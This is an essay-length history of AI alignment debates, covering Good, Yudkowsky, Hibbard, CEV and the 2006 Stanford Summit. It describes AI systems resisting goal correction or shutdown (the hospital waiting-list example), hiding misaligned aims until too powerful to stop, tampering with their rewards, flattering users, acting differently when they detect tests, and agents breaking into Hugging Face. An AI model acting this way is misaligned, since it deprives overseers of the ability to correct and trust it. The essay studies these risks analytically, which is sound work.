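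Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people cannot catch up this way. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T Ford. Someone might eventually build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but not before others had built the racing car. They also point out that screens already put information into the brain quite well. To do better, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how to do that.

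Vinge's less ambitious projects have succeeded on a scale he might not have expected. More than a billion people now use AI through ordinary screens and keyboards. They can hand over much of their thinking to it without surgery, but they can still stop using it more easily than they could switch off a machine that made up most of their mind.

Yudkowsky nevertheless now suggests human enhancement as a main route to survival, or even the main one, if people can first delay advanced AI, according to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025). The enhanced people would work out how to build a superintelligence safely, or find some other solution, rather than try to outthink one. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the same supplement, suggests that people a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice when they were rationalising and to stop expecting clever ideas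 to work when they would not.

This use of enhancement avoids the race with AI, but it still requires the enhanced people to have good values and be willing to help everyone else. It also takes time. If the method changes the genes of embryos, the first enhanced people would need about twenty years to grow up before they could start on the problem, so the delay in AI would have to last at least that long.

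## Could a self-improving machine be built to keep good aims?

Much depends on the aims of superintelligent machines, whether people merge with them or live alongside them. Someone has to give a machine good aims, and the machine has to keep them while it rewrites the program that contains them.

### "Docile enough"

Six years before his famous 1965 paper, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" that would end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he added the condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. According to Gizmodo, people who quote the passage nearly always omit both this condition and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that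 human survival depended on building such a machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

The proviso is close to circular, because people can rely on a machine's advice about controlling it only if the machine is already docile. A machine that isn't docile has no reason to give honest advice, and people who are less intelligent than the machine may be unable to check what it tells them. A docile machine might still help people make the next one docile, and so on, but mistakes would accumulate. If each machine had a 99% chance of passing on its docility, the chance that it survived 100 generations would be about 37%.

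Other writers of the time hoped to lock the machine up. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Every hour of the masters' time would give the prisoners 114 years to plan, and they would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Yudkowsky tested this idea in his AI-box experiments, playing the AI and typing messages to a volunteer who only had to keep refusing to release it. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, volunteers let him out in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005. He later said he had lost two other games. The evidence is weak because he never published the conversations, but he persuaded those three volunteers with only human intelligence.

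Fixed rules have different weaknesses. Vinge thought safe ones would make a machine less capable than its rivals. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws are always ambiguous and need judges to apply them. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the laws governing its behaviour.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first thought that a superintelligence would need no moral instruction. In an essay at Read the Sequences, he recalls believing, but not being certain, that killing people was wrong. He thought a "generic superintelligence" could work out the answer because it would reason better than any person.

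A reasoner needs some standard for judging which answers are better. A chess program finds good moves because its programmers made checkmate the goal, and a faster computer makes it better at chess without changing that goal. Similarly, a machine could learn everything about human morality and have no inclination to act on it, as an atheist can master the rules of a religion without following them. People do revise their goals by thinking about them, but they draw on other motives when they do, such as sympathy and a wish to be consistent. Nobody has shown that a machine would have those motives unless its builders put them there.

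The *Timeline* dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. He changed his mind gradually. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes himself in 2001 as "fighting a rearguard action against the truth", raising the probability of the alternative little by little while finding new reasons for the same plan. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published that June, belongs to this transition. In it he no longer trusted every superintelligence to discover what was right, and he treated benevolence as something that programmers have to design. But he still trusted a well-built AI to discover what was right, and he hoped that every team that designed one properly would end up with the same AI, whatever the team's own opinions.

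### Why a machine might not resent its makers

Yudkowsky wanted the design to work under very pessimistic assumptions. He was cautious like an engineer who designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, rather than a forecaster who bases the bridge's revenue on half the expected traffic. He assumed that the AI would become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that nobody could restrain it by force, and that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes. He also ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being slow or misinformed, because the AI would not stay that way.

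Yudkowsky thought that most people misjudged the danger because they read human motives into machines. People resent orders, hit back when attacked and abuse power because such behaviour helped their ancestors to survive and have children. An AI has no such ancestors, so he considered the robot uprisings in films absurd. In his view, a machine would not hate serving people, or feel gratitude or pity, unless something in its design produced those feelings.

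This removes one reason to expect a revolt, but a machine might still resist its makers without resenting them, because it can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on and controls more resources. The argument also fits the language models of 2026 less well than the hand-designed AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. Developers train these models on human writing, and the models learn to imitate the ambition, grievance and flattery that fill it.

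### Goals that a machine can doubt

*Creating Friendly AI* divides the work into three problems: which decisions are friendly (content), how the AI learns to make them (acquisition), and what makes it want to learn (structure). Yudkowsky concentrated on structure because he thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes and would need an AI that wanted those mistakes corrected.

An ordinary goal gives a machine no reason to want correction. Suppose an AI has three final goals and is certain of all of them. Its programmers decide that one was a mistake and try to delete that goal. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of the goals if it lets them, and all three if it stops them. It judges both futures by the goals it has now, so it prefers the second and stops the programmers if it can.

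People treat their lesser goals more flexibly. Someone driving to the airport turns back after hearing that the airline has cancelled the flight, because the drive was only a means of catching it. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should treat even its highest goals in roughly this way, as its best guess about something it does not fully know. He called this external reference semantics.

The idea depends on what the AI takes the word "friendliness" to refer to. Yudkowsky wanted it to refer to whatever the programmers were trying to describe when they wrote their list of instructions. The AI would then treat their words as evidence about its goal, and that evidence might be incomplete or wrong. If the word referred to the list itself, the list would be correct by definition, including any mistakes. If it referred to an entry in the AI's own memory, the AI could succeed by editing the entry.

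He worked out how strong this evidence could be. In his example, the AI starts out 90% sure that a certain action is friendly. It expects its programmers to approve of a friendly action about 80% of the time and to say nothing in nearly all the remaining cases. It expects them to object to an unfriendly action 90% of the time and to approve of it by mistake 1% of the time. In 100,000 imaginary cases, this gives:

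| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that it is friendly, given their response | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A single objection from a programmer is enough to reverse the AI's opinion. Silence makes it slightly more confident, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad. But all of this depends on the AI believing that its programmers know what friendliness is, which it believes because they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but did not think it fatal.

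### A hospital waiting list

An imaginary hospital shows the difference between a fixed goal and a correctable one. Programmers want patients to get treatment sooner, but they tell a machine to make the waiting list as short as possible. The machine can arrange extra operations, which would cut the list from 1,000 names to 600, or block all referrals from family doctors, which would eventually empty it.

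If the goal is fixed, the machine blocks the referrals. When the programmers notice and try to give it the goal they wanted, it predicts that with this new goal it would let the referrals through again and the list would grow. The correction is a mistake by the only standard the machine has, so it tries to prevent the change, even though it may understand what the programmers meant.

Now suppose that the machine treats the instruction as evidence of what the programmers want. It thinks they probably want a short list for its own sake but might want patients treated. It values the extra operations at 40 points in either case. Blocking referrals is worth 100 points if the programmers only want a short list, and minus 1,000 if they want patients treated. The machine can also ask them, at a cost of one point for the delay, and then choose the better plan. Its best choice depends on how sure it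 is:

| Confidence that the programmers only want a short list | Block referrals now | Arrange operations now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −10 | 40 | 93 |
| 99% | 89 | 40 | 98.4 |
| 99.99% | 99.9 | 40 | 99.0 |

Even at 99% confidence the machine asks, because a short delay does much less harm than a small chance of disaster. At 99.99% it goes ahead, and if it has misunderstood, patients go untreated. The decision also depends on its estimate of how bad a mistake would be. If it treated wrongly blocking referrals as a loss of 10 points instead of 1,000, it would stop asking at 98% confidence. A correctable goal therefore protects people only if the machine is uncertain when it should be and can estimate fairly well how bad people would find its mistakes.

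The machine also has to care about the right kind of correction. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. If its highest goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goals, the AI offers to rewire his brain so that he is completely satisfied. A better AI considers why he said what he did. His words are good evidence because he usually knows what he wants, and they would stop being evidence if the AI rewired him. This AI accepts his correction, but only after transforming the Midwest. Yudkowsky's final version remembers having been wrong before and checks with the programmer before acting.

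### Would it keep this structure?

A machine that can rewrite itself could remove all these safeguards. Yudkowsky argued that it would not want to, because it would judge any change by the goals it already has. On his website, he compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people killed and knows he would kill them after taking it. Bostrom made the same point in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, writing that someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

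A correctable AI would have a similar reason to stay correctable. It believes that it does not yet know everything it is trying to achieve, and making its present guess permanent would stop it from learning the rest. It would therefore see a rewrite that made it faster but unable to accept correction as a mistake.

But this reasoning applies to bad aims as well as good ones, since a contented murderer would refuse a pill that made him gentle. In Bostrom's paper, a well-meaning team accidentally builds a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Sandberg and Yudkowsky both think they may have invented this example, according to Mindplex. Bostrom also worried about a less obvious failure, where a superintelligence creates a world that people would now find attractive but that has permanently lost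 something essential to a good life.

An AI that wants to keep its aims might also fail to do so. Gandhi could swallow the pill by mistake, and an AI could approve a new version of itself without foreseeing how it will behave. Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical theory of how a mind could safely change itself, including the part that makes the changes. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI accepts a new version only if it can prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Gödel showed that no consistent system of mathematics that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the AI cannot accept a version that reasons with the same system. It can accept one that uses a weaker system, but that version will need a still weaker successor. Researchers have since found partial ways around the problem, mostly by requiring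 less than proof.

Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that the AI's goals would go wrong without anyone noticing. Such an AI would probably realise that it and its programmers were now opponents, and it would pretend to be friendly until it was too powerful to stop. He proposed a "flight recorder" that would store every input, so that programmers could reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment and search for the point when it decided to hide its intentions. Because this would take a great deal of resources, he also suggested a less demanding version that would keep a readable record of the AI's thoughts, which the AI could not alter. This second version would work only if the AI's wish to hide something appeared in the record, in a form people could recognise, before the AI had hidden that wish.

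### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Hibbard thought that learning was more fundamental to intelligence than reasoning, and he wanted to protect people through the rewards that machines learn from. In 2001 he proposed first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more intelligent machines, as their basic emotions. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (Hibbard), people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it.

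He had anticipated that a machine built simply to maximise average happiness might kill unhappy people, so his model was a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention to whoever needs it most. He also wanted the machines to have no interests of their own, because people would not be able to follow the machines' thoughts well enough to resolve a conflict of interest.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a drug that made everyone happy would satisfy a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions and learn that happiness goes with friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a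 tape recording. This comparison assumes what he needed to prove, which is that the machine would care about happiness itself. Hibbard wants his wife to be happy, and her voice is a sign that she is, but a machine rewarded for such signs might want them whether or not anyone was happy.

Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared the proposal to a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy days instead. He later acknowledged that the story might be a legend.

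Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using that kind of network and that no superintelligence would confuse a smiley with a person. He had also replaced the design with a 2004 version in which one part of the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and people reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. Another part learns how to act and gets its reward from the happiness that the first part recognises. The machine would go on learning from people, so they could keep correcting it.

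Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused the ability to tell two things apart with the ability to judge which one is good. Any superintelligence could tell a smiling person from a microscopic smiley, but it might still class both as things to produce. Suppose its training examples are three human smiles, labeled good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, labeled not good. The rules "human smiles are good" and "smiling shapes are good" both fit all fifteen examples. The rules give different results only when the machine meets a smiley or becomes able to make one. Greater intelligence would not help it choose between them, because the examples don't show which rule the programmers had in mind.

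Hibbard thought people would supply the missing information. He argued that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley is not a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to agree. Yudkowsky saw the same flaw as in the original proposal, since the machine could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He also doubted that people would correct the machine in time. A young machine cannot cover the galaxy with smileys, so nobody would have a reason to correct its inclination to do so. Once it is a superintelligence, Yudkowsky wrote, the vast number of tiny smiling faces would outweigh people's "frantic frowns."

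| | Hibbard | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Could the machine tell a person from a smiley? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it classify them as people do? | Yes, if it gets its reward for agreeing with people | Only if its designers know which rule it has learned |
| What would it do once it could produce its own reward? | Continue to promote people's long-term happiness | Produce whatever counts as happiness or agreement most cheaply |
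| When would correction work? | Throughout its life | Only before it became too powerful |

Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of imagining a machine that was intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to recognise a person. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, such as one in which the machine counts everyone who dies as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared such refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Yudkowsky's example was consistent, because his machine knows what people mean but isn't trying to do it. But he had shown only that the training examples allow the wrong rule, and people also learn from limited examples and usually don't learn absurd rules. Experiments would be needed to show how often a machine would learn one, and neither man could carry them out in 2006.

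Hibbard later moved partway toward his critics on rewards. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) explains that a machine built only to maximise reward may take control of the reward, and cites new work by Hibbard on machines that instead value states of the world. But in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he called the Singularity Institute "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values".

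### Could anyone guarantee it?

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) also reasonably objected that the AI in Yudkowsky's design was supposed to accept "good" and "valid" changes to its goals and reject "mistaken" ones, but that nobody had defined these words. The AI could apply the full definition of friendliness only once it was superintelligent, because doing so required analysing the minds of most of humanity. Until then it would need other values to guide its learning, and the design left those to the programmers.

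Yudkowsky conceded that the theory was "confessedly incomplete". To finish it, he would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, the information that reaches the AI's senses and the calculations it can perform. He wanted the AI to be able to improve morally, as people can, rather than have its values fixed in advance, because an AI that preserved the morality of 2003 for ever would also preserve its mistakes. Most American women could not vote in 1900, and he thought people of the future would almost certainly regard the people of 2003 as barbarians.

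By 2006 Yudkowsky could not think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, apart from a standard result about the value of information, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. He was now looking for a design that he could prove would never violate certain conditions, however often the AI rewrote itself. Hibbard didn't believe such a proof was possible and wrote that "more likely" to be friendly was "about as good as it gets".

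Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, also doubted that a self-improving machine could be built to keep good aims. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in years. But in a 2006 essay, *Apparent Limitations on the "AI Friendliness" and Related Concepts*, he argued that the world is too complex for anyone to guarantee what a self-modifying AI will eventually do. He became the Singularity Institute's director of research the following year and left the post in 2010. That October he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which rejected the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end humanity. Goertzel preferred to build simple general AIs, teach them and learn from how they behaved.

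He was right about the limits of proof. A proof can show that a program meets a written description, but not that the description captures what people want or that the program's picture of the world is accurate. It could still rule out some failures, just as an engineer's calculations can rule out some causes of a bridge collapse but not a collision with a ship. Goertzel's alternative, experimenting on simple AIs, helps only if more intelligent ones behave similarly and people have time to apply the lessons. In the 2003 dispute with Hibbard, Goertzel had suggested that much of the disagreement depended on how quickly the Singularity would develop.

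### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Even a machine that did what its programmers meant would be dangerous if they meant the wrong thing. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky tried to state what a superintelligence should aim at, assuming someone knew how to give it an aim. He wanted the superintelligence to work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

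In the simplest case, one man wants a diamond and asks for the left-hand box, but the diamond is in the right-hand one. If he knew that, he would ask for the right-hand box, so that is the one to give him. Yudkowsky extended this from mistakes about facts to mistakes about values. A man who wants revenge might not want it if he had more time to think, or if he were as forgiving as he would like to be.

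The machine would make such predictions for everyone and act only where they agreed, or cohered. Yudkowsky wanted it to require much stronger agreement to do something that living people could not understand than to stop them from doing something they would regret. He saw the procedure as a starting point, since the people it modelled might want to replace it.

The plan answers Hibbard's objection about undefined words better than *Creating Friendly AI* did, because it says what would make an aim correct. It also answers Yudkowsky's worry about preserving the morality of one period. But it raises at least four difficulties:

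1. People's improved wishes might not agree. A devout Catholic and a devout atheist might come closer together if they knew all the facts, but a sadist who learned more might only become a better-informed sadist. If agreement is rare, the machine will do very little.
2. The result may depend on how the machine carries out the improvement. Someone who reads the best arguments for equality before the best arguments for liberty might end up with different views from someone who reads them in the opposite order. Somebody has to choose the order, or a rule for combining the results.
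3. The machine would have to be superintelligent before it could discover its own aim. This was Hibbard's objection of 2003, and the new plan leaves it standing. Something else has to keep the machine safe while it learns.
4. Living people might hate the outcome. Yudkowsky considered letting someone look at the result and veto it, but a person who could reliably judge it would need much of the wisdom that the machine was supposed to provide.

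Yudkowsky later ruled the plan out for a first superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that such an aim was far too complicated to get right on a first attempt. He thought building a limited machine that lets people correct it or switch it off was less hopeless, though he did not think anyone knew how to do that either.

### Trained values in 2026

At the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky described Friendly AI as a failed project, according to Mindplex. His plans required programmers to understand the AI's goals well enough to design them, but developers today train models whose inner workings they largely cannot read. Mindplex's writer replied that people cannot see inside one another's minds either, yet they manage to live together. But people have similar brains and roughly equal strength, and a superintelligence would differ from them in both.

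The usual training method resembles Hibbard's proposal more than Yudkowsky's. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The second model's scores then serve as the reward for training the first. Developers also write principles they want a model to follow and have AI judge the model's answers against those principles.

An event in April 2025 gave some support to both Yudkowsky and Hibbard. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, partly because the company had given more weight to their thumbs-up ratings. The model had learned to produce signs of approval, as Yudkowsky would have expected. The correction that Hibbard relied on also worked, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the model had no power to prevent the withdrawal.

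Hibbard was also right that machines could learn human concepts. Any leading model can explain why nobody would want a galaxy full of smileys. But Yudkowsky's objection was about what machines aim at, and a model that can explain what people want does not always act on it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, states that "Alignment is not solved". It cites recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

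The AI Security Institute points out that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Developers are therefore well short of the standard in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky wanted them to "oversolve" the problem, with plenty of safety margin.

Tests give limited reassurance if a model can detect them, because it might behave differently when it detects no sign of a test. Suppose a model detects signs of a test in 900 of 1,000 test cases. Only the other 100 would show how it behaves without those signs. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 100, testers could be only 95% confident that its failure rate in such cases was below about 3%.

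Developers can also read what a model writes while it reasons, which is close to Yudkowsky's cheap flight recorder. They commonly have one AI check another's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. This works only if a plan to hide something appears in the written reasoning before the model carries it out, the same condition Yudkowsky set in 2001. The AI Security Institute found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

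## Who should do the steering?

Even if engineers learn how to give a machine aims and make it keep them, somebody still has to choose the aims, and people disagree about them. In the hospital with the waiting list, surgeons, patients and taxpayers might each want the same machine to do something different. In the early 2000s, people proposed four main candidates to make that choice: a small group of careful programmers, individuals trading in a market, elected governments, and a single authority for the whole world.

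### A small project that gets there first

The Singularity Institute wanted a few people to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky (2006) made the best case for this in the draft chapter that criticized Hibbard's smiling faces proposal. He sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. A plan that needs everybody fails if one group refuses. A plan that needs a majority, such as passing a law, can work but may take decades, and most movements that attempt one achieve nothing. A local plan needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. He thought raising $100 million would be hard, but far easier than changing world politics.

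This argument is about what is practical and leaves out consent. A successful project would decide the future of billions of people who had never heard of it. Yudkowsky (2004) tried to meet this objection in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by proposing that the machine act on everyone's considered wishes instead of its programmers' opinions. But outsiders would have to trust the programmers to build it that way, and could not dismiss them if they didn't. Several teams might also each believe they were the careful one and hurry to beat the others.

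The plan has become much more expensive since then. In 2026, a leading AI company needs data centres that cost billions of dollars, so it needs investors and customers, who have their own views about what its AI should do.

### Markets and individual choice

The Extropians distrusted any central plan. More and Tom W. Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, when they were students at the University of Southern California. According to *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanist politics, some Extropians wanted to keep a minimal state, but most wanted private firms to take over even policing and national defence. Tom Bell proposed a community called Extropia in international waters, where people would live only under rules they had agreed to.

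Their best argument was that planners lack the knowledge to steer technology well. The Extropian essay *Order Without Orderers* explains that a complex order, such as a market, can arise without a designer if its members follow suitable rules. When frost ruins a coffee harvest in Brazil, the price rises and millions of people drink a little less coffee, though few of them have heard about the frost. No planner could collect everything those people know about their own tastes and budgets. By the same reasoning, no committee can know which inventions people will find useful, so it is better to let many people experiment. Most mistakes will then be small, and people can decline technologies they dislike, such as brain implants.

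Markets steer technology badly when a mistake harms people who had no part in the deal. For example, an AI company worth $50 billion might expect to earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a risky system. If the system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion, the average cost to them is $20 billion, twice the profit. Even if a court makes the company pay, its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. The risk therefore costs them only about $1 billion on average, so they stand to gain by releasing the system.

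*Order Without Orderers* also requires people to follow the rules and somebody to enforce contracts and property rights. Nobody could enforce them if one machine outgrew everyone else, as Yudkowsky expected. In "Shared AI Wins", part of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that AI projects that shared their work would beat one that kept to itself. If so, no machine would get far enough ahead to ignore the rules. The Extropian answer therefore depends on many firms advancing together during a takeoff.

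### Democratic regulation

James Hughes, a sociologist who later ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought that libertarian politics would keep transhumanism on the fringe. In a 2002 strategy paper, which Gleiberman (2023) describes in *Effective Altruism*, he urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make new technologies safe, effective and available to everyone. He developed this view in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), arguing that people should be free to change their own bodies and minds, while democratic governments should test the methods and help poorer people afford them.

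Hibbard wanted to regulate machine intelligence too. He thought laws would work only if a broad public movement supported them, as movements had supported environmental and consumer safety laws. He also wanted treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Regulation gives a say to people who bear the risk but do not own the machine. An inspector could stop the $50 billion company from releasing its system. Voters could replace a government that regulated badly, but they could not replace the staff of a private project. But officials may not understand what they are regulating, laws stop at national borders, and governments can misuse AI themselves.

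Hughes met this last objection at the Institute's second Summit, in 2007, when he suggested that only governments should own dangerous AI, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, answered that governments had caused most of the 262 million violent deaths of the twentieth century. He also doubted that anyone could stop people from building AI in secret, and concluded that everyone should support the Institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first. The death toll is a good reason to fear a government monopoly on AI, but it gives little reason to trust a private project that would hold the same monopoly without answering to voters.

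Another speaker, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, made a milder proposal, that outsiders should be able to read the source code of AI. He quoted Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and survive. Hall thought people survive partly because outsiders audit corporations' books. Reading source code would have worked better for the hand-written AI that people expected in 2007. Inspectors cannot simply read a trained language model, so they have to test it and examine how the company trained and uses it.

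### A single authority for the world

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It could leave most of life unregulated and contain as much variety as a liberal democracy.

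All singletons can solve coordination problems that defeat separate states. Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else gain the advantage fails if nobody is outside the ban. A singleton could end arms races, prevent one group from using a technological lead to seize everyone's resources, and stop competition from pushing people into lives they would not choose. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He pointed out that political units have long been growing, from bands of hunters to nation states and international organisations.

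His main objection was that "all the eggs are in one basket." When a state ruins itself, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake or invade it, and better-run countries serve as models for reform. None of this would help inside a bad singleton, which might also use surveillance and mind control to last forever.

Suppose that ten independent states each have a 10% chance of falling to a ruinous regime this century, and that a world government would have the same chance.

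| | Ten independent states | One world government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone is under a ruinous regime | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Chance of extinction, if any ruinous regime would kill everyone | 65% | 10% |

Having many states is much safer if the worst a regime can do is oppress its own people, but a single authority is safer if any one state could destroy the world. Joy's fears about self-copying technologies therefore support Bostrom's singleton better than they support his own proposal for voluntary restraint. The figures are also based on the assumption that a world government would be no worse than an ordinary one, which might be false if ambitious people fought harder to control it.

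Bostrom proposed a single authority, or singleton, but left open who would run it. A friendly AI project would probably produce a singleton if it succeeded, and so would a world parliament with enough power. It matters a great deal which of them becomes the singleton, because nobody outside it could change it afterwards.

### The Stanford Summit of May 2006

Supporters of several of these answers met at the Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed a question for each of nine speakers. The novelist Cory Doctorow's was "Will our technology serve us, or control us?", and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion to benefit humanity.

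Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the event, and admission was free. The co-sponsors were the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website, the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a design studio called MINE, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and the hedge fund Clarium Capital. Several had close ties to people on the stage. Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, sat on the board of United Therapeutics. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, ran Clarium and moderated the event with Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director.

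Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the Institute the main force behind the meeting and praised it for winning Thiel as an adviser and patron. Emerson wrote in to say that the meeting was a Stanford event and that Yudkowsky's work had particularly impressed Thiel.

Three days before the Summit, Hibbard complained in an open letter that none of the speakers would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought Hughes was the obvious choice and asked why nobody had invited him. Bostrom might raise the subject, but Hibbard knew of nothing he had written in favour of regulating AI. Hibbard also suggested the Dalai Lama, as an ethical leader with an interest in science. Jeff Medina replied, advising him to submit questions instead, and Hibbard sent two messages.

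The complaint was fair. The organisers had invited people who wanted to build superintelligence, as well as a critic, McKibben, who wanted to stop the research and appeared from Maine on a life-size 3D display. But they had invited nobody whose main proposal was to license and inspect the builders. Hughes did speak the following year.

Hibbard also wrote that Yudkowsky had contempt for regulation and that the Institute apparently meant to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react. He thought this was very unlikely to happen. A month earlier, in the comments at Fight Aging!, a reader named Kip Werking had raised a similar suspicion, asking why people who feared the Singularity would be a disaster were working so hard to bring it about. Emerson replied that the Institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was a viable way to make an intelligence explosion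 acceptable, and would build a Friendly AI only if the research showed that it was.

Werking then quoted the Institute's own website, which said that it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" and mentioned no such condition. Emerson admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date, which fits Yudkowsky's change of mind about whether superior minds would be ethical. Emerson's condition made the plan more cautious, but the Institute alone would still have judged whether its research had succeeded.

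### Getting it right the first time

The Institute's researcher Anna Salamon opened the 2009 Summit, in New York, with a talk on the question Yudkowsky had brought to Stanford. Salamon's *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, which survives in a rough transcript, made four claims:

1. Intelligence can radically transform the world.
2. An intelligence explosion may be sudden.
3. An uncontrolled one would kill people and destroy nearly everything they care about.
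4. A controlled one could save them.

To support the third claim, she argued that almost any goal is easier to reach by rearranging matter, and that people are made of matter. She thought a superintelligence might have little reason to keep people as trading partners, because it could design better ones. She also argued against the hope that it would ignore people as people ignore ants, since people have left less and less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it.

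Salamon compared an intelligence explosion to an atomic bomb, which nobody can steer once it has gone off. Steering therefore meant choosing in advance what kind of mind to build. She said that most possible minds are unpredictable, but engineers do not need to understand them all, just as a bridge builder needs only one bridge that will stand.

She asked her audience to make gradual progress in research on moral psychology (to learn what people value), the theory of prediction in computer science, and how people make decisions. She warned that they would have to get it right the first time. Her request makes sense if the explosion is as sudden as she feared. But she spoke of "our" values as though everyone inside and outside the hall shared them. Psychologists can find out what people value, but somebody still has to decide what to do when those values conflict, and she did not ask her audience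 to vote, campaign or write to a legislator about it.

### Who makes history?

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier studied mainly American writing about the posthuman future since the 1960s. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds three visions of that future, each with its own idea of what drives history:

- In the Promethean vision, individuals make history by using technology to remake themselves, with no limit on their liberty.
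- In the spontaneous vision, the market does it, by putting to use knowledge that no single person has.
- In the scalar vision, the driving force is rational calculation, which adds up individuals' interests over the long term.

The Extropians combined the first two visions. Max More wanted people to transform themselves and trusted markets to coordinate the results. The Singularity Institute and Bostrom fit the scalar vision better. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would combine everyone's wishes, and Bostrom judged policies by their effect on billions of years of future lives.

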